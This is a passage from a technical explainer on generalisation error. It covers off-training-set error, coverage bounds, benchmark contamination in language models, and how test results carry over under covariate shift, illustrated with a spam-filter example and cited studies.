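$$0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.495,$$

about a hundred times what it was with no data. The expected i.i.d. error falls slightly over the same step, from 0.005 to 0.00495. The Gibbs learner has the same figures, because a random guess at a coin-flip label is wrong half the time too.

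The error rises because the training example usually removes the easy message from the test, not because the learner has become worse at labelling either message. A program that ignored the data and always gave the same two answers would show the same rise. Grossman and colleagues prove that such a program's expected off-training-set error is constant when sampling is uniform (all inputs are equally likely). They add that this seemingly obvious fact can fail when sampling is not uniform.

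The direction of the change depends on which message has the uncertain label:

| Messages | Error with no data | Error after one example |
|---|---|---|
| Common label known, rare label a coin flip | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| Common label a coin flip, rare label known | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Equally common, one known and one a coin flip | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Uneven sampling can therefore raise the error, but only when the remaining inputs are harder, on average, than those tested before. Common inputs tend to enter the training set early, so this happens if the prior already determines the labels of common inputs but not those of rare ones.

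A deck of cards shows why uniform sampling prevents a rise. Write each possible input on a card and shuffle the deck. Deal the first few cards face up as training examples and use the next card as the test. The learner could instead see one more card and take its test on the card after that. By itself this doesn't make the test harder or easier, because every position in a shuffled deck is equally likely to hold any of the cards. If the learner ignored the extra card, it would face the same problem as before. The distribution with the larger training set is therefore a refinement of the other, and the proof goes through. Under uniform sampling, the expected off-training-set error of the Bayes-optimal learner never rises, and the same is true of the Gibbs learner with a suitable loss. (Repeated training examples don't affect this, since a repeat leaves the set of unseen inputs unchanged.)

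If some inputs are more common than others, the common ones tend to come early in the sequence and the rare ones late. Moving the test one place later then changes which inputs it is likely to contain.

Grossman and colleagues note that for some sampling distributions the error rises with every new distinct input. They left open whether it can rise over one range of training-set sizes and fall over another. An example with three possible messages shows that it can. One message has a known label and makes up 98% of mail. The other two make up 1% each, and a single coin flip decided the label of both. With no data, the expected error is 0.01. After one example it is 0.49, because that example is almost always the common message and the learner has to guess the label of the other two. After two distinct messages it is zero, because at least one of them must be rare, and its label reveals the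 label of the other rare message. A developer who saw only the rise from 0.01 to 0.49 could easily conclude that the extra data was harmful.

### When the error stays the same

Under uniform sampling, the error might not fall either. Grossman and colleagues work out exactly when the Bayes-optimal learner's expected error is constant in the case of two labels and no noise, where every target is a string of $N$ zeros and ones.

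The expected off-training-set error is the same for every number of distinct training inputs from 0 to $N-1$ if and only if the prior is what they call a relative ideal. This means that there is a central string $g$ such that changing one of a string's labels from agreeing with $g$ to disagreeing with it never makes the string more probable. Formally, if $u$ disagrees with $g$ everywhere that $v$ does, and possibly elsewhere, then $\Pr(u) \le \Pr(v)$.

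The expected error stays constant only if no training data would give the learner reason to change its guesses about unseen inputs. It can then answer with the same string $g$ throughout. Suppose the learner has seen every input but one. Two strings fit the data, and $g$ can be the best guess only if the string that agrees with $g$ on the last input is at least as probable as the other. Applying this to one label after another gives the definition.

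For example, suppose there are three messages and at most one of them is spam. The possible strings are 000, 100, 010 and 001, and each has probability 1/4. The centre is 000, because every change away from it makes a string equally probable or impossible. The expected off-training-set errors are:

| Distinct messages seen | Bayes-optimal | Gibbs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
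| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The Bayes-optimal learner does learn something from the message in the training set. A quarter of the time, that message is spam, so the other two cannot be, and the expected error on them drops to zero. In the other three quarters of cases, the probability that each remaining message is spam rises from 1/4 to 1/3, which raises the expected error. The two effects cancel exactly on average.

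The Gibbs learner improves over the same range. It starts with models that contain spam three quarters of the time, and the data rule out some of its unnecessary guesses. When one message is left, the only uncertain case is a fifty-fifty choice, on which both learners do equally well. Grossman and colleagues also left open how the gap between the learners behaves in general.

The uniform prior behind the no-free-lunch theorems is also a relative ideal. It makes every string equally probable, and the error stays at 1/2. Any prior that makes the labels independent of one another is also a relative ideal, whatever the labels' probabilities. Under such a prior, a filter's expected error could start at 1% and stay there, because the training data carry no information about the labels of unseen messages. A low error outside the training set is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the learner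 has generalised from its examples.

### One target at a time

All the results so far average over the targets that the prior allows, but a developer faces only one target. Suppose there are two equally common messages, and the prior gives probability 0.40 to the labels 00, 0.35 to 01 and 0.25 to 11. The table shows each learner's expected off-training-set error for each target.

| Target | Prior | Bayes-optimal, no data | Bayes-optimal, one example | Gibbs, no data | Gibbs, one example |
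|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.425 | 0.233 |
| 01 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.475 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.292 |
| Average | | 0.325 | 0.30 | 0.428 | 0.333 |

With no data, the Bayes-optimal learner guesses the more probable label for each message separately. The first has label 0 with probability 0.75 and the second has label 1 with probability 0.60, so it guesses 01. If 01 is the target, it makes no mistakes. If it is then trained on the first message, with label 0, that rules out 11 and leaves 00 and 01. Because 00 is more probable, the learner changes its guess about the second message to 0, which is wrong. If it is trained on the second message instead, it keeps its correct guess about the first. The learner's expected error on this target therefore rises from 0 to 0.5, although its average error over all targets falls.

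The learner's inference was sound, but the target happened to be one it predicts poorly. Even the i.i.d. error for this target rises from 0 to 0.25.

Grossman and colleagues connect a rise like this to a fall in the average error over all targets. If sampling is uniform and the learner never faces an exact tie between two labels, its expected error on a possible target can rise only if the prior is not a relative ideal, in which case the average error must fall at some point. A fall in the average doesn't force a rise for any particular target, although their abstract describes the connection as an "if and only if". For example, if the possible strings are 00 with probability 0.6 and 11 with probability 0.4, the learner starts by guessing 00, and one example reveals the whole string. The average error falls from 0.4 to zero, and the error doesn't rise for either string.

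Loog and Viering give an example with noise that they take from Grünwald and Kotłowski. A learner predicts the flips of a fair coin, starting from a prior that treats every probability of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Before seeing any flips, it correctly gives heads a probability of 1/2. After one flip, it gives the side it saw a probability of 2/3, and its expected log loss rises from 0.693 to 0.752. The loss then falls as the learner sees more flips. The prior is correct, and the learner is always predicting a new flip. Loog and Viering think one could construct a similar rise in loss for practically any Bayesian estimation task.

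Some learners do have guarantees that hold for each target separately. Sellke and Yin study maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable and uses no prior. When it fits a bell curve with unknown variance to data that follow a bell curve, the expected log loss is infinite with one or two examples, then falls with each additional example, whatever the true variance. They prove the same for several related families of distributions. These results are about estimating a distribution from fresh draws, so they don't cover errors outside a training set.

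### What the averages mean for one evaluated model

Suppose training leaves two possible targets, with posterior probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and they disagree about every unseen message. The Gibbs learner's expected off-training-set error is 0.18, but the model it produces is either right about every unseen message, with probability 0.82, or wrong about all of them, with probability 0.18. One unseen message with a known label would be enough to tell which. An expected error can therefore poorly describe the model that a company is about to use. Grossman and colleagues list the spread around their averages as an open question.

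Unlike the theorems, a held-out test measures the actual model and needs no prior. The theorems are more useful for decisions the test doesn't settle, such as whether to retrain afterwards with the held-out messages added to the training data. Doing so cannot raise the expected i.i.d. error of an ideal learner with a correct prior. But the test score applies only to the old model, and for some targets the new model will be worse.

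Even a learner with the correct prior can go wrong if it misjudges how its training data were chosen. In the model used by Grossman and colleagues, the probability that an input enters the training set doesn't depend on the target. Companies often collect data in ways that break this assumption. Suppose a company receives two messages, and the probability is 0.4 that both are spam, 0.3 that only the first is and 0.3 that only the second is. An employee picks one of the spam messages at random and forwards it to the filter's developers. A learner that assumes the message was chosen regardless of whether it was spam will favour "spam" for the other message, by 0.4 to 0.3, and be wrong with probability 0.6. A spam message is more likely to be forwarded when it is the only one, and a learner that accounted for this would guess "not spam" and be wrong with probability 0.4.

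Baxter describes off-training-set error as the expected loss under $P$ with the training inputs removed, so the test inputs still come from $P$. Adding a training example changes the mix of test inputs, much as the company's new dealings with its supplier changed its April mail, but never adds an input outside the support of $P$. The theorem that rules out a rise in this error under uniform sampling therefore applies to unseen March messages but not to the Thai ones.

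Uniform sampling is a poor description even of March mail, because it would require every possible message to be equally likely. A real inbox receives the same newsletter many times and almost never receives most of the messages someone could write. So the guarantee that off-training-set error won't rise doesn't apply to an ordinary spam filter, even one with a perfect prior. But the jump from 0.005 to 0.495 depended on a single message making up 99% of the mail, so that one training example removed nearly everything from the test.

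## When is error on unseen inputs close to ordinary test error?

In the two-message example, the single training example usually accounted for 99% of the distribution, but few training sets account for that much. When a training set accounts for only a small part of the distribution, the error on unseen inputs must be close to the i.i.d. error, which a held-out set measures. Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2005), in *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, worked out how close the two errors must be and how to check this from the training set alone.

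### The gap is at most the sample coverage

The sample coverage $c$ of a training set is the probability that a fresh input from $P$ already appears in it. The remaining probability, $1-c$, is the missing mass. Every fresh input is either seen or unseen, so the i.i.d. error is a weighted average:

$$e = c\,e_{\text{seen}} + (1-c)\,e_{\text{off}},$$

where $e_{\text{seen}}$ is the error on fresh draws whose input is in the training set. Subtracting both sides from $e_{\text{off}}$ gives

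$$e_{\text{off}} - e = c\,(e_{\text{off}} - e_{\text{seen}}).$$

The two errors on the right are probabilities, so they differ by at most 1. This gives the difference bound:

$$|e_{\text{off}} - e| \le c.$$

The weighted average also gives a ratio bound. Mistakes on seen inputs can only add to $e$, so $e$ is at least $(1-c)\,e_{\text{off}}$, and therefore

$$e_{\text{off}} \le \frac{e}{1-c}.$$

Roos and colleagues prove both bounds in their Lemma 1, with a slightly different argument. Neither bound assumes anything about the target or the learner, and the labels can be noisy.

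The memorising filter described earlier had seen 60% of incoming mail and had an i.i.d. error of 20%. The difference bound puts its error on unseen messages at no more than 80%. The ratio bound gives $0.2/0.4$, or 50%, which is exact because the filter never errs on a message it has seen. Roos and colleagues use only the difference bound in the rest of their paper, since it depends on coverage alone. But the ratio bound is far stronger for a model that makes few mistakes. With 5% coverage and an i.i.d. error of 0.0003, the difference bound allows an off-training-set error of 0.0503 and the ratio bound only 0.00032.

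### Judging coverage from repeats

Nobody can calculate $c$ exactly without knowing $P$, but the number of repeated inputs in a sample is a good indication of it. If many of a company's training messages are copies of one another, the next message is likely to be a copy too.

The classic estimate of the missing mass, named after Irving J. Good and Alan Turing, is the fraction of examples that appear exactly once in the sample, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it. An example that appears only once is new relative to the rest of the sample, just as a fresh input might be. The fraction of such examples therefore equals, on average, the missing mass of a sample with one example fewer.

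An estimate of the missing mass can still be wrong by a large factor when that mass is tiny. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that no estimator is consistent in relative error for every distribution. This matters little for the difference bound, which needs only a rough upper limit on $c$.

Roos and colleagues wanted a guaranteed limit that works for small samples with few repeats, where the existing Good-Turing bounds were too loose. Their argument resembles the birthday problem. Let $q$ be the total probability of the $m$ most probable inputs. A training set of $m$ examples contains at most $m$ different inputs, so its coverage $c$ cannot exceed $q$. If $q$ were large, many of the examples would come from these $m$ inputs, and some would probably be repeats. A sample with few repeats is therefore evidence that $q$ is small, and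 so that $c$ is small too.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, all different. If $q$ were 0.1, about 100 of them would come from the 1,000 most probable inputs. The probability that 100 draws from 1,000 inputs are all different is greatest when the inputs are equally likely, and even then it is about 0.6%. Allowing for variation in the number of draws raises this to about 1%, so $q$ is probably below 0.1. The bound on $q$ is the smallest value at which the calculated probability of so few repeats is at most $\delta$. For $m$ examples with no repeats, the bound at 95% confidence is roughly $2.5/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.08 for 1,000 examples and 0.025 for 10,000.

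Let $r$ be the number of repeats, meaning the number of examples minus the number of different inputs among them. The exact bound then requires a computer, but Roos and colleagues also give a weaker closed form. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$c \le 3\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\left(\ln\frac{4}{\delta} + 2r\ln m\right)}.$$

They computed the exact version, at 95% confidence, for datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers use to compare learners. Some of the results are:

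| Dataset | Examples | Repeats | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 4,177 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Adult | 32,562 | 25 | 0.096 |
| Musk | 6,598 | 17 | 0.167 |
| Letter Recognition | 20,000 | 1,332 | 0.650 |
| Breast Cancer (Original) | 699 | 236 | 1.0 |

For the Abalone dataset, a model with an i.i.d. error of 20% has an error between about 16% and 24% on unseen inputs. The closed form would allow a gap of up to 6.9 percentage points instead of 3.8. For Breast Cancer, the bound is uninformative because it is at least 1, and two error rates can never differ by more than 1.

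A large bound doesn't imply a large gap. With 1,332 repeats, at most 2,664 examples in Letter Recognition have a duplicate, so the Good-Turing estimate of coverage is at most 0.13, far below 0.65. Roos and colleagues say the Good-Turing bounds are probably preferable for large samples with many repeats, such as those in language modelling.

A developer who has both the training set and a held-out set can avoid most of this. The number of held-out inputs that also appear in the training set follows a binomial distribution with probability $c$, so the coin-toss bounds apply to it directly. Better still, the developer can discard those inputs and measure the error on the rest, which are independent draws from the unseen part of $P$.

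### Why the bound holds for every model at once

The ordinary guarantee for a held-out test requires the model to be fixed before the test. The bound of Roos and colleagues does not, because it limits the coverage, which depends only on the inputs in the training set. If the coverage is below the limit, the difference bound holds for every function from inputs to labels. It therefore holds however rich the class of models is, even if a developer chooses a model after studying the training data or chooses one that has memorised it.

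The result limits only the gap between the two errors, so the developer still needs a separate bound on one of them. Suppose the company trained its filter on 10,000 distinct messages, and the filter made no mistakes on 10,000 held-out messages. The coverage is then at most about 0.025 and the i.i.d. error at most about 0.0003, each with 95% confidence. Both limits hold together with at least 90% confidence, and when they do, the ratio bound implies that the error on unseen messages is at most about 0.00031.

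Coverage counts only exact repeats, so it is easy to lower. Suppose the company adds the arrival time, to the microsecond, to each message. No two inputs are then the same, so coverage is practically zero and the two errors coincide. The memorising filter could ignore the time and still recognise mass mailings by their text. Its error would be 20% on both measures, although before the change it was wrong on half of all unseen messages. The filter is no better at handling new mailings. Wolpert used off-training-set error to separate recall from generalisation, and after this change it no longer does so.

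With continuous inputs, such as exact lengths, repeats have probability zero in theory. Roos and colleagues note that they still occur in practice, partly because people round or truncate measurements. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's example with finitely many inputs, each input consists of 40 yes-or-no features, and all combinations are equally likely. A million examples then cover less than a millionth of the possibilities, so the expected error on unseen inputs differs from the expected ordinary test error by less than one in a million.

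### When most inputs have been seen

At the other extreme, suppose the training set covers 99% of incoming mail. The difference bound is then useless, because a filter that classifies all of that mail correctly could have an i.i.d. error of 1% and still be wrong about every unseen message.

Only one in 100 messages is unseen, so the filter's average performance is still good. Whether that is enough depends on what the unseen messages are. If they include court summonses, the filter's error rate on them deserves more weight than their 1% share of messages. The ratio bound can still help if the i.i.d. error is small compared with the missing mass. For example, an i.i.d. error of 0.0003 would limit the error on unseen messages to 3%.

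### Does overlap defeat the no-free-lunch theorem?

Baxter argued that the no-free-lunch theorem has little relevance to ordinary learning because it requires a test distribution that gives probability zero to every input in the training set. A single fixed distribution can do this for every possible training set only if its support is disjoint from that of the training distribution $P$. Baxter compared this to training a neural network to recognise faces using images of handwritten characters.

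He also considers input spaces so large that training and test sets almost never share an input. He claims the theorem's negative conclusion doesn't apply there either, because the sets could still share one. On his account, some overlap between the two distributions is enough to avoid the conclusion, without any assumption about the target.

The earlier example of a million equally likely inputs with coin-flip labels provides a test of this claim. Training and test inputs come from the same distribution, so their supports are identical. A learner that memorises 1,000 different training inputs is right about those and guesses on the other 999,000. Its expected i.i.d. error is

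$$0.001 \times 0 + 0.999 \times 0.5 = 0.4995.$$

No learner can do better under this prior. In general, overlap reduces the expected error from $1/2$ to $(1-c)/2$ at best, and all of that reduction comes from recalling training examples. With 1,000 possible inputs and 1,000 independent training draws, coverage would average about 63% and the expected error would fall to 0.18. So overlap can help a lot when coverage is high, but it changes almost nothing in the very large input spaces Baxter had in mind.

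Baxter is right that the test distribution behind $e_{\text{off}}$ depends on the training data, so an average of $e_{\text{off}}$ over training sets is not the expected error under any one fixed distribution. This dependence also explains why the error could rise with more data in the two-message example, and it is a good reason to be careful with such averages.

But the dependence doesn't explain the theorem's pessimistic conclusion. Baxter likens it to an adversary who chooses the test after seeing the training data, but the rule only removes the seen inputs and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which changes the probability of any event by at most $c$, or 0.001 in the example. The result also doesn't require averaging over training sets. Under the uniform prior it holds for each one separately, and Baxter accepts $e_{\text{off}}$ as a reasonable measure for a single training set.

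Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject a similar explanation from Wolpert, who suggested that his theorem is compatible with the positive results of learning theory because the two concern different errors. They cite Roos and colleagues, who showed that the two errors are often almost equal. The explanation is instead the uniform prior. If the labels followed a simple, discoverable rule, the learner's error on unseen inputs would fall, although the coverage would still be 0.001.

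Roos and colleagues use their result to dispute Wolpert's claim that, without prior assumptions, training error is meaningless for unseen cases. They are right that any confidence bound on the i.i.d. error carries over to unseen inputs when coverage is low, whatever the target, though the bound still holds only with a given probability.

### Test questions in the training data

In all of this, the held-out set is independent of the training data. That fails when test questions leak into the training data, as often happens with language models trained on text from the web. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the questions has leaked, the score is a mixture:

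$$\text{score} = \lambda \times \text{accuracy on leaked questions} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{accuracy on the others}.$$

This has the same form as the weighted average behind the difference bound, but $\lambda$ can be much larger than $c$. A model may have seen 30% of a benchmark's questions and almost none of the questions its users will ask. The score can therefore be far from the error on unseen inputs even when coverage of $P$ is low.

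*Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports searches for benchmark questions in large collections of training text. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web pages, the searches found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. But finding a question in the training text doesn't show that a model memorised the answer, or that the model would have got the question wrong without seeing it in training.

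One way to measure the effect is to write new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems to match it in difficulty. When other annotators tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.83% of the time, against the 20% expected by chance.

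Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved more than half of them. Models that gave higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Zhang and colleagues concluded that leakage of GSM8k into the training data was probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on similar problems or used GSM8k scores to choose between versions of a model.

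Researchers can isolate the effect of leakage by controlling it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models with up to 8 billion parameters on the same text, except that one model in each pair also received test questions. They randomly assigned each question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The score of the model that received no test questions is approximately what the other model would have scored without the leak.

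*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) used these models to simulate tests of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of them leaked. It compared the raw score with two corrections. One gives less weight to questions the model appears to have memorised. The other also uses a second language model to predict whether the model would have answered those questions correctly without the leak. The table gives the typical error of each score in percentage points.

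| Leaked questions | Raw score | Less weight to suspected leaks | Prediction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

With 30% of the questions leaked, the raw score can be at most 30 points too high, so an error of 29.2 points means the model went from wrong to right on nearly all the hard leaked questions. Excluding suspected leaks doesn't fix the score, because the remaining questions are easier than the original test. When easy questions leak, the model would have answered them correctly anyway, and both corrections make the score worse. A developer who knows only the fraction of questions that leaked can't tell whether the hard or the easy ones did.

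The corrections also need the developer's cooperation. Wei, Li and colleagues propose that developers add some test questions to the training data at known rates, to learn what memorisation looks like in that model. Their simulation covers only exact copies.

A memorised answer can be useless for even a slightly different question. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models (up to 344 million parameters) on text that included up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test made up of competition problems. With about 100 copies, scores on the original problems rose to their maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to that of models that hadn't been trained on the test, which was close to zero. Phi-2's results on new school problems show that larger models can have real ability as well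 as memorised answers, so we can't tell from a score on leaked problems alone how much of each a model has.

Leakage may matter less for comparing models than for measuring one. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared accuracy on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. Models deliberately trained on the test questions scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the originals, after a correction for differences in difficulty. Yet 47 public models, many from around 2024, ranked almost the same on both versions, with a correlation of 0.997. This is reassuring for someone choosing between those models, but it doesn't help bound a single model's error, which depends on the absolute score. The paraphrase test also misses models that trained on paraphrases of the questions, although Xiao and Cheng could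 detect those with newly written ones.

Even a test with no leaks and low coverage is evidence only about unseen inputs from $P$. Both $e$ and $e_{\text{off}}$ weight messages by how often they arrived in March, so the bounds on the gap between them don't apply to the Thai messages or to the new mix of invoices in April.

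## How far does a test result carry over to a different mix of inputs?

The supplier's invoices rose from one message in 5,000 in March to one in ten in April, which raised the filter's error rate from 0.0002 to 0.1. The company can still use the March test to bound the April error rate if it knows something about how the mix of messages has changed.

Suppose that the correct labels stay the same (covariate shift) and that $P$ gives positive probability to every input that $Q$ can produce. The density ratio is

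$$w(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

It is $0.1/0.0002 = 500$ for the invoices. For all other messages, which became slightly rarer to make room, it is about 0.9.

### Two bounds on the new error

Let $L(x)$ be the model's loss on input $x$, between 0 and 1, and let $e_P$ and $e_Q$ be its average loss under $P$ and $Q$. If $B$ is the largest density ratio, then

$$e_Q = \sum_x Q(x)L(x) = \sum_x w(x)P(x)L(x) \le B\,e_P.$$

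For the filter this gives $500 \times 0.0002 = 0.1$, which equals its April error. The bound is exact whenever all the mistakes fall on the inputs whose share has grown the most.

The other bound uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of inputs:

$$|e_Q - e_P| \le \max_A |Q(A) - P(A)|.$$

If each mistake has a loss of 1, the bound follows because the inputs on which the model errs form one such set $A$, whose probabilities under $P$ and $Q$ are the two error rates. Here the distance is $0.1 - 0.0002 = 0.0998$, so this bound is exact too. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, trace the first result of this kind to 2007 work by Ben-David and colleagues. The 2007 version has a distance twice as large and an extra term for labels that change.

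If the company knows only that $e_P$ is at most 0.0003, the ratio bound for the April invoices is 0.15 and the total variation bound is 0.1001. Now suppose that half of March's mail came from customers, and in May all of it does. No message has become more than twice as likely, so the ratio bound is 0.0006. The total variation distance is 0.5, so the total variation bound is 0.5003, which is nearly useless. The ratio bound is better for a broad, moderate change, and the total variation bound is better for a large change in a small part of the mail.

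### Rare subgroups

After 10,000 tests without a mistake, the filter's error rate is at most $100 \times 0.0003$, or 3%, under any mix of inputs $Q$ that makes no message more than 100 times as likely as it was in the tests.

We can see why by turning the March test into a test on $Q$, keeping each message with probability $w(x)/B$ and discarding the rest. The roughly $n/B$ messages that remain are independent draws from $Q$. With $B = 100$, the 10,000 messages shrink to about 100, and the rule of three gives 3/100. The method goes back to John von Neumann, and Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) call it wasteful in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* because it uses $B$ examples on average for each one it keeps.

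A subgroup is a special case. If it makes up a share $p$ of $P$, and $Q$ contains nothing else, every message in it becomes $1/p$ times likelier. Its error is therefore at most $e_P/p$. For 10,000 tests without a mistake, this gives:

| Subgroup's share of $P$ | Expected number in the test | Bound on its error | Chance that the test has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 3% | practically 0 |
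| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 30% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | none | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | none | 90% |

For the subgroup that makes up one message in 10,000, the formula gives 300%, so the filter could be wrong about every message in it. More than a third of such tests would contain no messages from that subgroup.

The remedy is to test the subgroup directly. If the model makes no mistakes on about 300 messages drawn at random from the subgroup, its error rate there is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. For a subgroup that makes up one message in 1,000, the company would need about 300,000 ordinary test messages to get the same bound.

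### Importance weighting

Both bounds use only the model's overall error and assume the worst about where its mistakes fall. If the company knows the density ratio of each held-out message, it can use the mistakes themselves. It multiplies the loss on each message by the message's ratio, then takes the average:

$$\hat e_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,L(x_i).$$

On average this equals $e_Q$, because multiplying by $Q(x)/P(x)$ cancels $P(x)$ and leaves $Q(x)$.

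Suppose half of March's mail comes from customers, where another filter has an error rate of 9%, and half from colleagues, where its error rate is 1%. In May, customers send 80% of the mail. The ratios are 1.6 for customers and 0.4 for colleagues. A held-out set of 10,000 March messages will contain about 450 mistakes on customers' mail and 50 on colleagues' mail, so the weighted estimate is

$$\frac{450 \times 1.6 + 50 \times 0.4}{10{,}000} = 0.074.$$

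The true error in May is $0.8 \times 9\% + 0.2 \times 1\%$, also 7.4%. The standard deviation of the estimate is about a third of a percentage point. Even if the company knows that the March error is exactly 5%, the ratio bound limits the May error to at most 8%, and the total variation bound limits it to at most 35%.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied these weights for training models. With plenty of data, the density ratio is the best weight if none of the candidate models is correct, but equal weights are best if one of them is. This exception does not apply to evaluation, because an imperfect model's average error depends on the mix of inputs, whatever family of models it came from.

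The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(E_P[w^2L^2] - e_Q^2\right) \le \frac{d_2}{n}, \qquad \text{where } d_2 = E_P[w^2] = \sum_x \frac{Q(x)^2}{P(x)}.$$

The quantity $d_2$ is also the average ratio under $Q$. Cortes and colleagues point out that its logarithm is the Rényi divergence of order 2, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, $d_2$ is 1. A common rule of thumb for how many examples remain useful is the effective sample size,

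$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2},$$

which is roughly $n/d_2$ in a large sample. For the change in customers' mail, $d_2$ is 1.36, so 10,000 messages are worth about 7,400. For the invoices it is about 51, so they are worth about 200.

Even an effective sample size of 200 is optimistic, because the estimate depends on how many of the supplier's invoices happen to be in the held-out set. On average there are two, and the filter blocks every one. Each adds $500/10{,}000$, or 0.05, to the estimated April error. With one invoice the estimate is 0.05, with two it is the correct 0.1, and with four it is 0.2. The set has a 13.5% chance of containing none, which makes the estimate zero. All the weights are then equal, so the formula for the effective sample size gives the full 10,000, with no sign that the test has missed the problem.

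Cortes and colleagues prove that, for a single model fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$e_Q \le \hat e_w + \frac{2B\ln(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For the invoices, after 10,000 tests without a mistake, the 95% bound of Cortes and colleagues is 0.27. This is far lower than the bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which is above 6 when losses range up to 500, but higher than the 0.15 and 0.10 from the two simpler bounds. Importance weighting helps little after a perfect test because the weighted estimate is zero for every $Q$.

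### When the weights are unbounded or wrong

For measurements on a continuous scale, there is often no largest ratio. Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, compares two bell curves with the same width whose centres are 0.05 standard deviations apart. They are almost indistinguishable, yet the ratio grows without limit far out in one tail. This does little harm here because such extreme values hardly ever occur under either distribution, and $d_2$ is only about 1.0025.

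The weighted estimate becomes unreliable when $P$ is much narrower than $Q$. For two normal distributions, Cortes and colleagues show that $d_2$ is finite only if the standard deviation of $P$ is more than about 0.71 times that of $Q$. If $P$ has a standard deviation of 1 and $Q$ one of 10, a sample from $P$ contains very few points far from the centre, and those few get very large weights. The largest weight grows in proportion to $n^{0.99}$, almost as fast as the sample size, so a handful of points determine the estimate.

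They also trained classifiers on simulated data with these weights. When the spread of the training data was 0.75 times that of the new data, the classifiers learned quickly. At 0.3 times, their error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training examples.

Practitioners often cap the weights so that a few points don't dominate the estimate. This lowers the variance but biases the estimate, and the bias is worst when the large weights are correct. With a cap of 100, the average estimate of the filter's April error would be 0.02 instead of 0.1. In the simulations, capping the largest 1% of the weights made the trained classifiers worse.

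In practice the company has to estimate the ratios. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) describes several methods. One is to train a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of March and April messages, and gives a particular message odds of four to one of coming from April, the estimated ratio for that message is 4. Shalizi warns that estimating the ratio is as hard as estimating a probability density, which is very hard when each input has many features.

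Rare inputs are the hardest case. A sample of 1,000 March messages will probably contain no invoice from the supplier, so it gives the company almost no basis for choosing between a ratio of 100 and one of 5,000. If the company chose 250, half the true ratio, its estimate of the April error would, on average, also be half the true value.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Another approach, conformal prediction, uses a held-out set to find a range around a model's answer that is wide enough to contain the right answer as often as required. Suppose a model predicts a number, and we know the size of its error on each of 99 held-out examples. If a new example comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest held-out error. For any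 model, the prediction plus or minus that held-out error is a 90% interval.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extend this to a new distribution $Q$ by weighting the held-out errors. For a new input $x$, the error on held-out example $i$ gets the weight

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_j w(x_j)}.$$

The rest of the weight goes to the new example. Its error is unknown, so the method counts it as infinite. The half-width of the interval is the smallest number such that held-out errors up to that size have total weight at least $1-\alpha$. If the ratios are correct, the interval contains the right answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

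"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" (Tibshirani et al., 2019) reports a test on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. The researchers created the shift by resampling the data, so they knew the true ratio of each input's frequency after the shift to its frequency before. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% prediction intervals contained the right answer 90.2% of the time without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting the calibration data by these ratios raised the figure to 90.8%, though results varied more between splits because the effective sample was smaller.

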